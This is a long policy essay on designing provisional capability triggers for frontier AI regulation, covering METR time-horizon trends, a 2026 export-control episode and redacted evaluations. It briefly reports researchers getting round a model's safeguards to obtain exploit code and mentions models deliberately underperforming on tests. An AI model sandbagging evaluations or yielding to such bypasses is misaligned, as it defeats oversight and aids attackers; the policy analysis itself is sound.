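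If people can easily give AI up again, the regulator should allow full adoption at once whenever the chance of harm is below

(1 + δ) × b ÷ (d + δ × b)

where δ is the weight given to the second period. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs it starts from give a plus.) Take b = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.9. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would allow AI only if the chance of harm were below 50 percent. Because use reveals the harm, the limit rises to about 66 percent. If adoption is irreversible, the same payoffs favour full adoption only below about 34 percent, and partial adoption from there to about 55 percent.

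Both sets of results follow largely from their assumptions about learning, and each assumption suits some dangers better than others. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. A regulator can watch those harms as they grow and respond to them. The first clear sign of a biological weapon might be the attack, so it makes more sense to learn about that danger in a laboratory.

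Neither paper supports leaving AI unregulated while the evidence comes in. When Acemoglu and Lensman recommend waiting, they mean waiting to adopt the technology, not to regulate it. They show that a regulator can improve on having no policy by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date and letting other industries decide for themselves whether to use it. Gans would let people use AI sooner, but he relies on a regulator who notices harm and can then curtail use. A government that postpones its rules while companies release models has neither the delay in dangerous industries that the first paper recommends nor the power to curtail use that the second relies on.

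A trigger requires two kinds of learning, one about the test and one about the danger. For tests, Anthropic's experience suggests that r is higher when a rule is in force, which weakens the case for waiting.

Both papers also treat the danger as a single fact that people gradually discover. This assumption fits a judgment about one model less well than it fits knowledge of how to make a weapon, because the model may be obsolete before the study ends.

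### What a legislative lag costs

Once legislators decide to act, a law still takes time to pass and come into force. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect about nineteen months later. METR's latest figures suggest that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double about 6.7 times during a 24-month lag, a roughly hundredfold increase. Public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. By the end of such a lag, they would manage tasks of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

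The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR has published slower ones for earlier periods:

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 7.1 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 51 times | 102 times |

The hundredfold figure could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that a recent and unusually fast trend will continue for two years, but developers may run short of money, chips or electricity, or AI may speed up its own development even more. The trend also comes from tasks with checkable answers. A model with a hundred times the time horizon isn't a hundred times as dangerous. It might have passed the dangerous point in the first month of the lag, or still be short of it at the end.

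Even the slowest rate in the table gives an elevenfold increase over two years, enough to affect the choice of rule. A law passed today will apply to the models that exist when it takes effect, and a larger share of those may be dangerous. In the earlier example, a ban on release with the weak test made a loss when 5 percent of models were dangerous. At 20 percent it would make a gain, because L needs to be only 1.3 times C. A legislature can therefore be wrong to put off work on a trigger even if the trigger isn't worth having yet.

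Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that legislation becomes difficult when passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models. He adds that oversight through regular reports has a similar problem, because so much could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Waiting for a validated measure lengthens the delay by the time validation takes.

### Official discretion in 2026

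While Congress waited in 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their strongest models. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model would count as a "covered frontier model", according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. A developer would then give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

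This arrangement has an indicator and a threshold, but developers can't look up either. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that the order set no deadlines for the government's responses and that developers would have little ability to challenge a decision. The order said it created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it invoked no statute that would allow it.

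The Commerce Department issued its export-control directive against Anthropic ten days later. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners with fewer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so the company cut off everyone.

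Anthropic says this was a false trigger. It tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all of them, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although another laboratory could fairly easily check the comparison with other companies' models. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it blocks more harmless requests too.

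The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports that OpenAI complied and that the administration cleared the model for a broad launch about two weeks later. The article calls the framework voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

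Discretion has advantages. Officials restricted the models three days after their release and reversed the decision in under three weeks, faster than any legislature could. They could also respond to a report that no scheduled test would have produced. The Center for American Progress, despite its criticism, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

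The disadvantages come from the lack of a published rule. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary, because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the model. Transformer also found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked, since the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Under a trigger, outsiders could at least compare the test result with the threshold. Discretionary decisions can also be wrong, but nobody can estimate how often if officials don't say what they were looking for.

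Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when a way around a model's safeguards is serious enough to act on. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft one that scores each technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same. However, Anthropic proposed the scale after the event, so a favorable result for its own case is unsurprising.

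The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said the public still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that even a classified threshold should be only a first screen, used alongside other evidence and with authority to update the criteria.

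The voluntary White House accord is at least more open, with a December deadline for auditors and a January deadline for internal standards. Stan also lists a January date for reviews by company boards. These deadlines may lead to better oversight inside the companies, but if a model alarms officials, they will still have to choose, as in June, between asking the developer to cooperate and using a power that Congress gave them for another purpose.

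Without a trigger, officials may therefore still intervene at their own discretion, so L and C should count only the harm a trigger prevents beyond what officials would have prevented anyway, and only the false alarms it adds. People who trust the officials and expect them to act quickly will see little benefit in a trigger, while those who expect them to act late or favour some companies over others may prefer even a fairly crude published test. A government can also have both a trigger and discretion, since a statutory trigger wouldn't by itself take away its export-control powers.

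Leicht expects more interventions of this kind. He thinks American politicians will soon try to control the speed of AI development, either because progress itself frightens them or because harmful incidents continue. They will ask for a clever way to do it, and if nobody has prepared one, he warns, "policymakers will reach for a flawed version". His examples of blunt measures include shutting down a laboratory or two, banning the release of new models, and calling in chief executives to tell them that AI is no longer allowed to improve itself.

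Leicht wants people to prepare three mechanisms for use in sequence: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress it may make in a given time. He has not abandoned his 2024 view that premature restrictions can backfire, because preparing a mechanism is different from imposing it. His warning is a forecast, and the June order is only one case, but the order is consistent with the warning. Officials who wanted to act within days used existing law, and it cut off far more people than they intended. A legislature that decides to wait can still draft a trigger and have specialists test the wording, which would shorten the delay if it later decides to act.

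## When "the science is immature" is a pretext

A legislature that waits for better tests depends on AI developers, because they hold much of the evidence. If they publish little of it, they can keep saying, accurately, that nobody knows enough to regulate them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe this problem in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that a very high standard of proof can block the rules that would produce the proof. They value evidence and don't accuse everyone who asks for it of bad faith.

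### How the evidence gets skewed

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it, so other developers could learn little from the episode. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing. They quote a legal guide that warns about an engineer reporting a possible design fault by email, because the email may later help the other side in a lawsuit.

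Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. Openly hateful statements about a group are fairly easy to find and train out of a model, but the model may keep subtler prejudices that are much harder to detect. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many benchmarks meant to test whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was. A legislator who relies on published results will therefore hear most about the dangers that are easy to test for.

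A record without accidents can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and engineers discounted warnings partly because of those flights.

Some of the evidence for a skew is weaker. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2 percent of which mentioned any possible harm. The papers date from 2008 to 2019, when few AI systems could do much damage, so the figure is a poor guide to research in 2026. A skew could also go the other way, since a company that wants to look powerful may advertise its models' dangerous abilities.

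### Process and substance

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak science can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they draw the opposite conclusion for process rules because these bring in the missing information. A trigger usually combines the two by requiring developers to run a test and limiting release if the result is bad.

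They apply the distinction to training compute. Compute is a poor proxy for danger, and they would want careful cost-benefit analysis before a law used it to keep models off the market. But if crossing the threshold only requires a company to register its model, a false trigger creates some paperwork, which they consider negligible next to the risks.

Their paper lists 15 process goals, including registering models, having outsiders assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions against the list. The European Union had put nine goals fully in place and five partly. China and South Korea each had three fully in place. Canada, the UK and the United States each had one, a government AI institute. No jurisdiction fully required outside risk assessments, and none let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of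 its competitors.

The American score is out of date, because state laws passed since then cover several of these goals. More importantly, the comparison counts rules without checking whether they produced better evidence. Britain had the lowest score of the seven, yet Chris Elmore, speaking for the Foreign Office, told Parliament in *USA* that Britain's AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before their release (Reed and Elmore, 2026). A government may learn more from a well-staffed institute with good relationships than from a reporting duty that companies meet with boilerplate.

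Process requirements can also become substantive ones. If courts can compare one developer's documents with another's, the documents start to define how careful a company must be. Casper and colleagues want this effect because they expect it to make developers compete on safety. But a company that objects to it is worried about lawsuits, which cost far more than paperwork, and it might respond by writing every document with a future judge in mind.

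### Tobacco

In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The next year, a cancer doctor told Congress, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." The doctor also warned against acting without a thorough understanding and then having to retract. By 1965 this amounted to asking Congress to treat a question as open after the government's own experts had answered it, though the same advice would have been prudent thirty years earlier. Casper and colleagues quote the testimony as an example of how the industry used doubt. The law Congress passed that year required cigarette makers only to print a mild health warning on the packet.

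S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run the company's campaign to play down the urgency of the health risks of smoking. He later broke with the company and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". He thought political decisions should rest on what is reasonable in the circumstances.

Green's "always" goes too far. The FDA normally demands proof before a company may sell a drug, which delays the drug rather than the regulation. Asking for proof favours the side that doesn't have to supply it. In 1965 the public had to prove that cigarettes were harmful, and in 2026 most AI laws similarly let a developer release a model unless somebody can show that it is dangerous.

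The analogy with AI fails because the evidence is different. By 1965 smoking had already killed a great many people, and researchers could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers. No such comparison is possible for an AI-assisted epidemic, because none has happened. The doubt about smoking was largely manufactured, whereas much of the doubt about capability tests is real, and some of the people who express it most strongly want stricter rules. Another difference, Hiscott notes, is that some leaders of AI companies publicise the risks of their own technology.

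The comparison holds up better on disclosure. British American Tobacco knew things about its product that the public didn't, and AI developers do too.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

A developer can keep the science immature by withholding information, without disputing any findings. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

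METR had very good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. According to METR's report, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the team also saw benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's results. Anthropic described the arrangement as "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

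METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, is very uncertain, and a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which it said might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

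Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Mowshowitz regrets that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue.

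Someone with only the public figures can reasonably believe that research has hardly sped up, or that it has nearly tripled in speed. The hidden evidence might not settle this. METR saw it and still gave a wide range, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. But that ambiguity is also a reason to let more people interpret the evidence.

METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report shows that an outsider can find flaws in a company's evidence. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a staff survey, that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and criticised the survey's small sample and question framing. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

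Cotra, again giving personal views, describes the harms of secrecy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Competitors can rarely share details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn about each other's safety methods mostly from what they publish. Scientists outside the companies, who gain much less from fast progress, can't join the discussion without data. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it was demanding or lenient. Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and concludes that companies and evaluators should produce and publish far more evidence.

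The dispute reached the British Parliament within weeks. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", which she called a trade-off. Byrne replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for the report in confidence by 11 December.

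Byrne's argument is stronger here. Fear of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it privately. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, or doubt that a committee has the staff to interpret the evidence. An expert regulator bound to secrecy would address both concerns, but no such regulator had asked for the evidence.

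The redactions slow the science, but they are poor evidence of a pretext. Anthropic's reason for them may well be sincere. If the details would help other companies automate their research, publishing them would worsen the problem that METR was measuring. Anthropic also let METR publish an alarming conclusion. In October, it had the right to veto or redact another METR review, of the risk that its models might act against people's intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that the company made no redactions. That review was lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's own internal report, so it is weaker evidence of how the company treats its most sensitive data. Most importantly, White did not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone legislation, and pointed instead to Amodei's proposals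 for AI safety laws.

### Telling a sincere request from a pretext

Motives are hard to observe, but conduct isn't. Transformer proposed one test, that people who really want evidence-based rules should name concrete triggers for action. Since Transformer also thought it premature to write particular triggers into law, a serious proposal would be enough to pass. Someone who asks for more evidence can fairly face five questions:

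- What evidence would be enough?
- By what date should legislators look again?
- Will you pay for the measurement, or at least let other people do it and publish the results?
- Will you accept duties to test and report in the meantime?
- Do you ask for equally good evidence when someone says that AI is safe or beneficial?

Martin Casado's essay from December 2024 does badly on all five. It doesn't say what evidence would be enough or who should gather it, sets no date for a review, and leaves little room for new reporting duties. Casado is also much less strict about favorable claims. He writes that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", and mentions cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors, without citing any studies. These claims may be true, but the safety of self-driving cars isn't evidence about whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen.

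Neither the 2025 Science paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues nor AEI's position looks like an excuse for doing nothing. In 2024, Bommasani and sixteen others asked for four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues found these so vague that one could argue existing reports already met them. The 2025 paper is far more specific and clearly accepts process duties. AEI accepts them too, since it supports mandatory transparency.

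The British government is serious about measuring, but has not said what it would do with a bad result. It pays for one of the best testing institutes in the world, and Elmore promised that the institute would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. But the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne in September that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That sentence commits them to nothing, and the letter contains no date and no finding that would lead to a law.

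Anthropic is harder to classify. It cited ambiguous thresholds when it dropped its commitment to pause, which was very convenient for the company. Tom's Hardware reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same. This condition is clear, but it depends on competitors' behaviour, not on evidence of danger. The company has since paused the release of its most advanced models anyway. It also paid for a biological trial and supports audits required by law. It does worst on letting others publish. In June, days after filing to sell shares, it announced that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. In November it redacted most of what METR found informative about the same acceleration. Still, thezvi found that Anthropic's August risk report revealed a lot that it didn't have to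 disclose, some of it alarming.

People who want strict rules now should answer similar questions. The permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill does not specify any safety result that would end it. Its sponsors can reply that Congress could repeal it, but opponents of regulation can equally say that Congress could pass a law later.

The questions can also mislead. Hiscott notes that tobacco companies spent heavily for decades on generating evidence that cast doubt on the harm from smoking, so paying for research is little proof of good faith if the company also controls what gets published. And an honest scientist in a new field may be unable to say in advance which result would be convincing. One bad answer is weak evidence of a pretext, but a claimant who fails all five questions and would lose money under the rule deserves much more suspicion.

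### Why the charge can be unfair

Developers benefit from the belief that capability tests are unreliable, but the tests do have limits. Models can reach the maximum score, results depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities, and the estimates have wide uncertainty intervals. METR, which doesn't sell AI models, has published most of the best evidence for these limits.

Independent scholars share the doubts. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp, and they thank Bommasani in their acknowledgements for discussions. They also point out that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 article had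 undisclosed ties to AI or technology companies. Readers should have been told about those ties, but the omission doesn't make the milestones wrong. Casper and colleagues' better objection was that the milestones were too vague.

Critics can call a request for more evidence a pretext without arguing against it. Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess which came from the debate on AI and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations do sound alike, but "we don't know enough yet" is true in some debates and false in others, and the wording doesn't show which. It would have been a correct response to the early alarm over GPT-2, for example. To show that a request for more evidence is unreasonable, a critic has to show that the existing evidence is good enough for the particular rule under discussion.

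Established companies may also gain from early rules. Hiscott describes a cynical interpretation of AI leaders' warnings, in which they emphasise or even exaggerate the danger so that regulators seek their guidance and let them shape their own oversight. Casper and colleagues argue that the process goals they propose would burden developers only lightly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to meet the most demanding ones. But a newcomer would have to hire the same lawyers and evaluators with far less revenue, so its complaint that regulation is premature might be sincere. California partly addresses this problem by requiring safety frameworks only from companies above a revenue threshold.

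## How a provisional, revisable trigger would be built

A provisional trigger binds developers now and includes a fixed procedure and date for its own revision. It lets a legislature act on today's tests while acknowledging their flaws. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on a draft of California's 2025 report on AI policy, wrote that lawmakers need some threshold and that every threshold will go out of date. It concluded that quick, regular and easy updating should be "a core design consideration".

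The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Newsom's request, advises legislators to choose a measure that fits the rule's purpose. Company size suits a rule that spares start-ups, test results suit a rule against misuse, and the number of users suits a rule about disruption to society. The report says legislators should then ask how early a developer can know the figure, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. It cites experience in New York as a warning that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them.

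No measure is good in every respect. User numbers, for instance, are available only after release. The working group therefore advises against relying on one metric, and would use compute, if at all, as an inexpensive first filter. It also wants regulators to be able to update the threshold values and replace the metrics themselves.

### An interim threshold with a safety margin

Legislators who choose a threshold before they know where the danger begins need a margin. It should cover the time it takes to notice a capability and build safeguards against it:

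threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose evaluators test every three months and safeguards take six months to build, so the trigger needs a lead time of nine months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 5.7-fold in that time, and a threshold of 40 hours gives enough warning of a danger that begins at about 226 hours. If they double every seven months, they grow 2.4-fold, and the same threshold gives enough warning of a danger that begins at about 98 hours.

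The margin fails if the danger begins earlier than legislators assumed, or if a single new model crosses the whole margin at once. Nobody has established at what time horizon models become dangerous, so any number chosen today is partly a guess, which is a good reason to make it easy to change.

### Actions graded by confidence

Grading the actions by severity helps when the test gives a wide range instead of a clear answer. A mere possibility can justify a light action, such as a month of extra testing, but a ban needs strong evidence.

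In an illustrative example, the threshold is 40 hours and the strongest model has a central estimate of 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The model's figures are roughly METR's May 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Tier | Fires when | Action | Date if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The upper bound reaches 40 hours | Outside testing and public reporting | Now, because 55 is above 40 |
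| 2 | The central estimate reaches 40 hours | Required safeguards | In about 4.8 months |
| 3 | The lower bound reaches 40 hours | Release stops | In about 8.0 months |

The second date comes from the number of doublings between 16 and 40:

3.6 × log₂(40 ÷ 16) = 3.6 × 1.32 ≈ 4.8 months

The third comes from the same calculation with 8.5 in place of 16, and assumes the interval keeps its proportions as horizons grow. On the same assumption, the first tier would have fired about 1.7 months earlier, when the central estimate was 11.6 hours. Developers would then have had about six months' notice of the safeguards and almost ten months' notice of the stop.

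Those dates assume a steady trend, but capability can jump when a new model arrives. A model with a central estimate of 76 hours would trigger all three tiers the day it was tested. The reading is also out of date, since public models have reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. The two task sets may not be comparable, but if they were, the second tier would be about two months away.

### What wide intervals reward

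The tiers have a side effect. This table keeps the central estimate at 16 hours and changes only the width of the interval, measured as a ratio:

| Interval | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7 to 29.7 hours (half as wide) | In 1.6 months | In 4.8 months | In 6.4 months |
| 8.5 to 55 hours | 1.7 months ago | In 4.8 months | In 8.0 months |
| 4.5 to 189 hours (twice as wide) | 8.1 months ago | In 4.8 months | In 11.3 months |

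A wide interval triggers the first tier sooner. A developer that wants to avoid outside testing therefore has a reason to narrow the interval by paying for more long tasks and human attempts, as advocates of early triggers hope. But a wide interval delays the last tier. A developer close to a ban on release would gain 3.3 months if the interval were twice as wide, and it could widen the interval by limiting the evaluators' time or access.

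One remedy is to stop release automatically three months after the second tier fires, unless the assessor finds that the model is below the threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. The stop would then come within 7.8 months, however wide the interval. The drawback is that a central estimate just above 40, which could easily be wrong, would lead to a ban if the assessor were slow or undecided.

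A gentler remedy is to treat the lower bound as at least half the central estimate. This changes nothing in the original example, where 8.5 is already more than half of 16. With the widest interval, it brings the stop forward from 11.3 months to 8.4. One half is also arbitrary, but the floor limits what a developer can gain from bad measurement without imposing a ban after every doubtful reading.

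The response to a wide interval should also depend on why it is wide. If the developer refused access, the assessor could apply the upper bound to all three tiers. If nobody has built enough long tasks, the developer is not to blame, and public money for new tasks would help more than a penalty.

### Several indicators

A second or third indicator protects against a test that tops out, that developers learn to game, or that misses a kind of progress, as pretraining loss misses reinforcement learning. The rule then has to specify how many indicators must cross their thresholds. Take the weak test from the earlier cost calculation, which catches 60 percent of dangerous models and clears 80 percent of harmless ones, and suppose that other tests are equally good and make their mistakes independently:

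| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 60 percent | 80 percent |
| Either of two tests | 84 percent | 64 percent |
| Both of two tests | 36 percent | 96 percent |
| At least two of three tests | 65 percent | 90 percent |

One test crossing its threshold should be enough to require outside testing, because a false trigger does little harm there. Stopping a release should require something closer to two tests out of three. But a single result should be enough for any action if evaluators watched the model carry out the dangerous task, because low scores on two question-and-answer tests wouldn't be a reason to doubt what they saw.

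Real tests don't fail independently. A model that deliberately underperforms may do so on every test, and the same careless elicitation can lower all the scores. The trigger should therefore use different kinds of indicators. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, suggested incident reports and, for AI research, measures of how people use a model. Neither depends on test scores, though an incident report about a biological weapon would come too late.

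More indicators also give officials more room to pick the result they like, so the rule should specify in advance how to combine them. The first filter needs particular care because a model it excludes may never be given the other tests. For example, a filter of 10^26 training operations would skip any model trained with less, however capable.

### When nobody can rule out the danger

Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025, and for more than nine months afterwards it could not show whether the risk was low or high. Legislators have to decide who bears the burden of proof in such a case. In the worked example, the developer bears it in the first tier but not in the last.

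Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would place the burden on developers throughout. A developer that uses a test to argue that its model is safe would have to list the assumptions behind the argument and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model there are at least three:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous task.
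- The evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's abilities.

Forecasts about future models depend on at least seven assumptions, including that milder abilities will give enough warning of the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot justify its assumptions.

Reviewers can use the list to see what to recheck, whatever penalty goes with it. The penalty is the difficult part, because a law that applied Barnett and Thiergart's standard strictly could halt frontier development at once. They see no clear way to justify full elicitation for a system that might act on its own. Halting development may be a defensible policy, but its supporters should argue for it as a moratorium.

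Painter, METR's policy director, expected the burden to become harder to meet for almost every danger. METR had spent months designing research tasks that took experts eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. He thought developers would soon be unable to argue that their models were incapable, and would have to argue that their controls work. A provisional trigger should allow for that. If a developer can't justify an assumption about a test, the law could require outside testing and safeguards, and let the developer avoid a stop by showing that the safeguards hold.

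### Draft laws from 2026

Several American drafts contain some of these parts. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the Secure AI Act, a Senate bill that would require providers of covered frontier models to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days in advance. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a discussion draft that would require large developers to publish risk frameworks and undergo a form of outside audit. Both would impose duties like those of the first tier.

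Two other proposals go further. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte with text dated 22 July. The other is the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, explained why the company had earlier asked only for transparency. He thought a law in 2023 or 2024 was likely to create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. By June 2026 he considered the dangers clear enough for compulsory testing and a government power to block a release.

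| Part | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| First filter | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger developers | Developers of models above 10^25 operations that also exceed a revenue or spending limit |
| Assessor | A licensed private verifier for the largest developers, reporting at least every six months | At least one qualified independent evaluator, within six months of enactment |
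| Review | Filter every two years; rules for company frameworks every year | Criteria for covered developers at least every year |
| Power to stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Several options, including an agency that must go to court |

Neither Anthropic's proposal nor OpenAI's sets a capability threshold. Anthropic suggests that a threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models take less computation to train. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, would not let the evaluator block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that most of what OpenAI's scheme needed, including the threshold definitions and the assessors, did not exist yet.

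### An assessor the developer does not control

An independent assessor matters most when a reading is close to the threshold, as when METR calculated 1.97 and Anthropic's limit was 2. But the FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire their own verifiers, so a developer could look for a lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules, and a verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved falls short. Losing the licence is the main penalty verifiers face, because the bill also shields them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

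Anthropic calls the problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, at least in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators. Random assignment seems the stronger protection, because an evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to please its client even if it owns no shares in the company.

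The House bill deals well with outdated tests. A verifier applying for a licence must explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and the government must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete. Verifiers can therefore adopt a better test without waiting for Congress. The bill also gives verifiers unredacted records and lets a Commerce Department official review whether the redactions in a public report are justified. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, Anthropic decided what to redact.

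Its weak point is the starting date. The duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after the government first licenses one that can take on a client. If officials license nobody, through lack of staff or interest, the duty never begins. A fixed date would prevent this, with a government laboratory serving as the verifier if no private one is ready.

### A review date and a body that can act on it

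Many regulators have promised reviews and then not held them, so the rule needs to name the official who must hold the review by the set date and the result it must produce. The FRONTIER Act requires an Under Secretary of Commerce to review its coverage thresholds every two years and publish a decision with reasons. This is better than a duty to consider the matter, but two years is far too long at METR's latest doubling rate. In the worked example, even a review after six months would come after the second tier.

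An event could start the review instead. The body might have to reopen the threshold after six months or when the best central estimate has doubled, whichever comes first. At present the doubling would come first, after about 3.6 months. Reviews this frequent could overburden a small agency and leave developers unsure what to prepare for. Each review should therefore cover only a few questions, such as whether the test still separates models and whether new evidence has changed the estimate of where danger begins.

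The body also needs a rule for replacing the indicator. Suppose it adopts a new set of tasks, and models that scored 30 hours on the old set score about 24 on the new one. To keep the trigger equally strict, the body should lower the threshold from 40 hours to 32. Without this step, an official could loosen the trigger by choosing harder tasks. The conversion is reliable only over the range of scores for which models have taken both tests, so the assessor should run the old and new sets together for a while.

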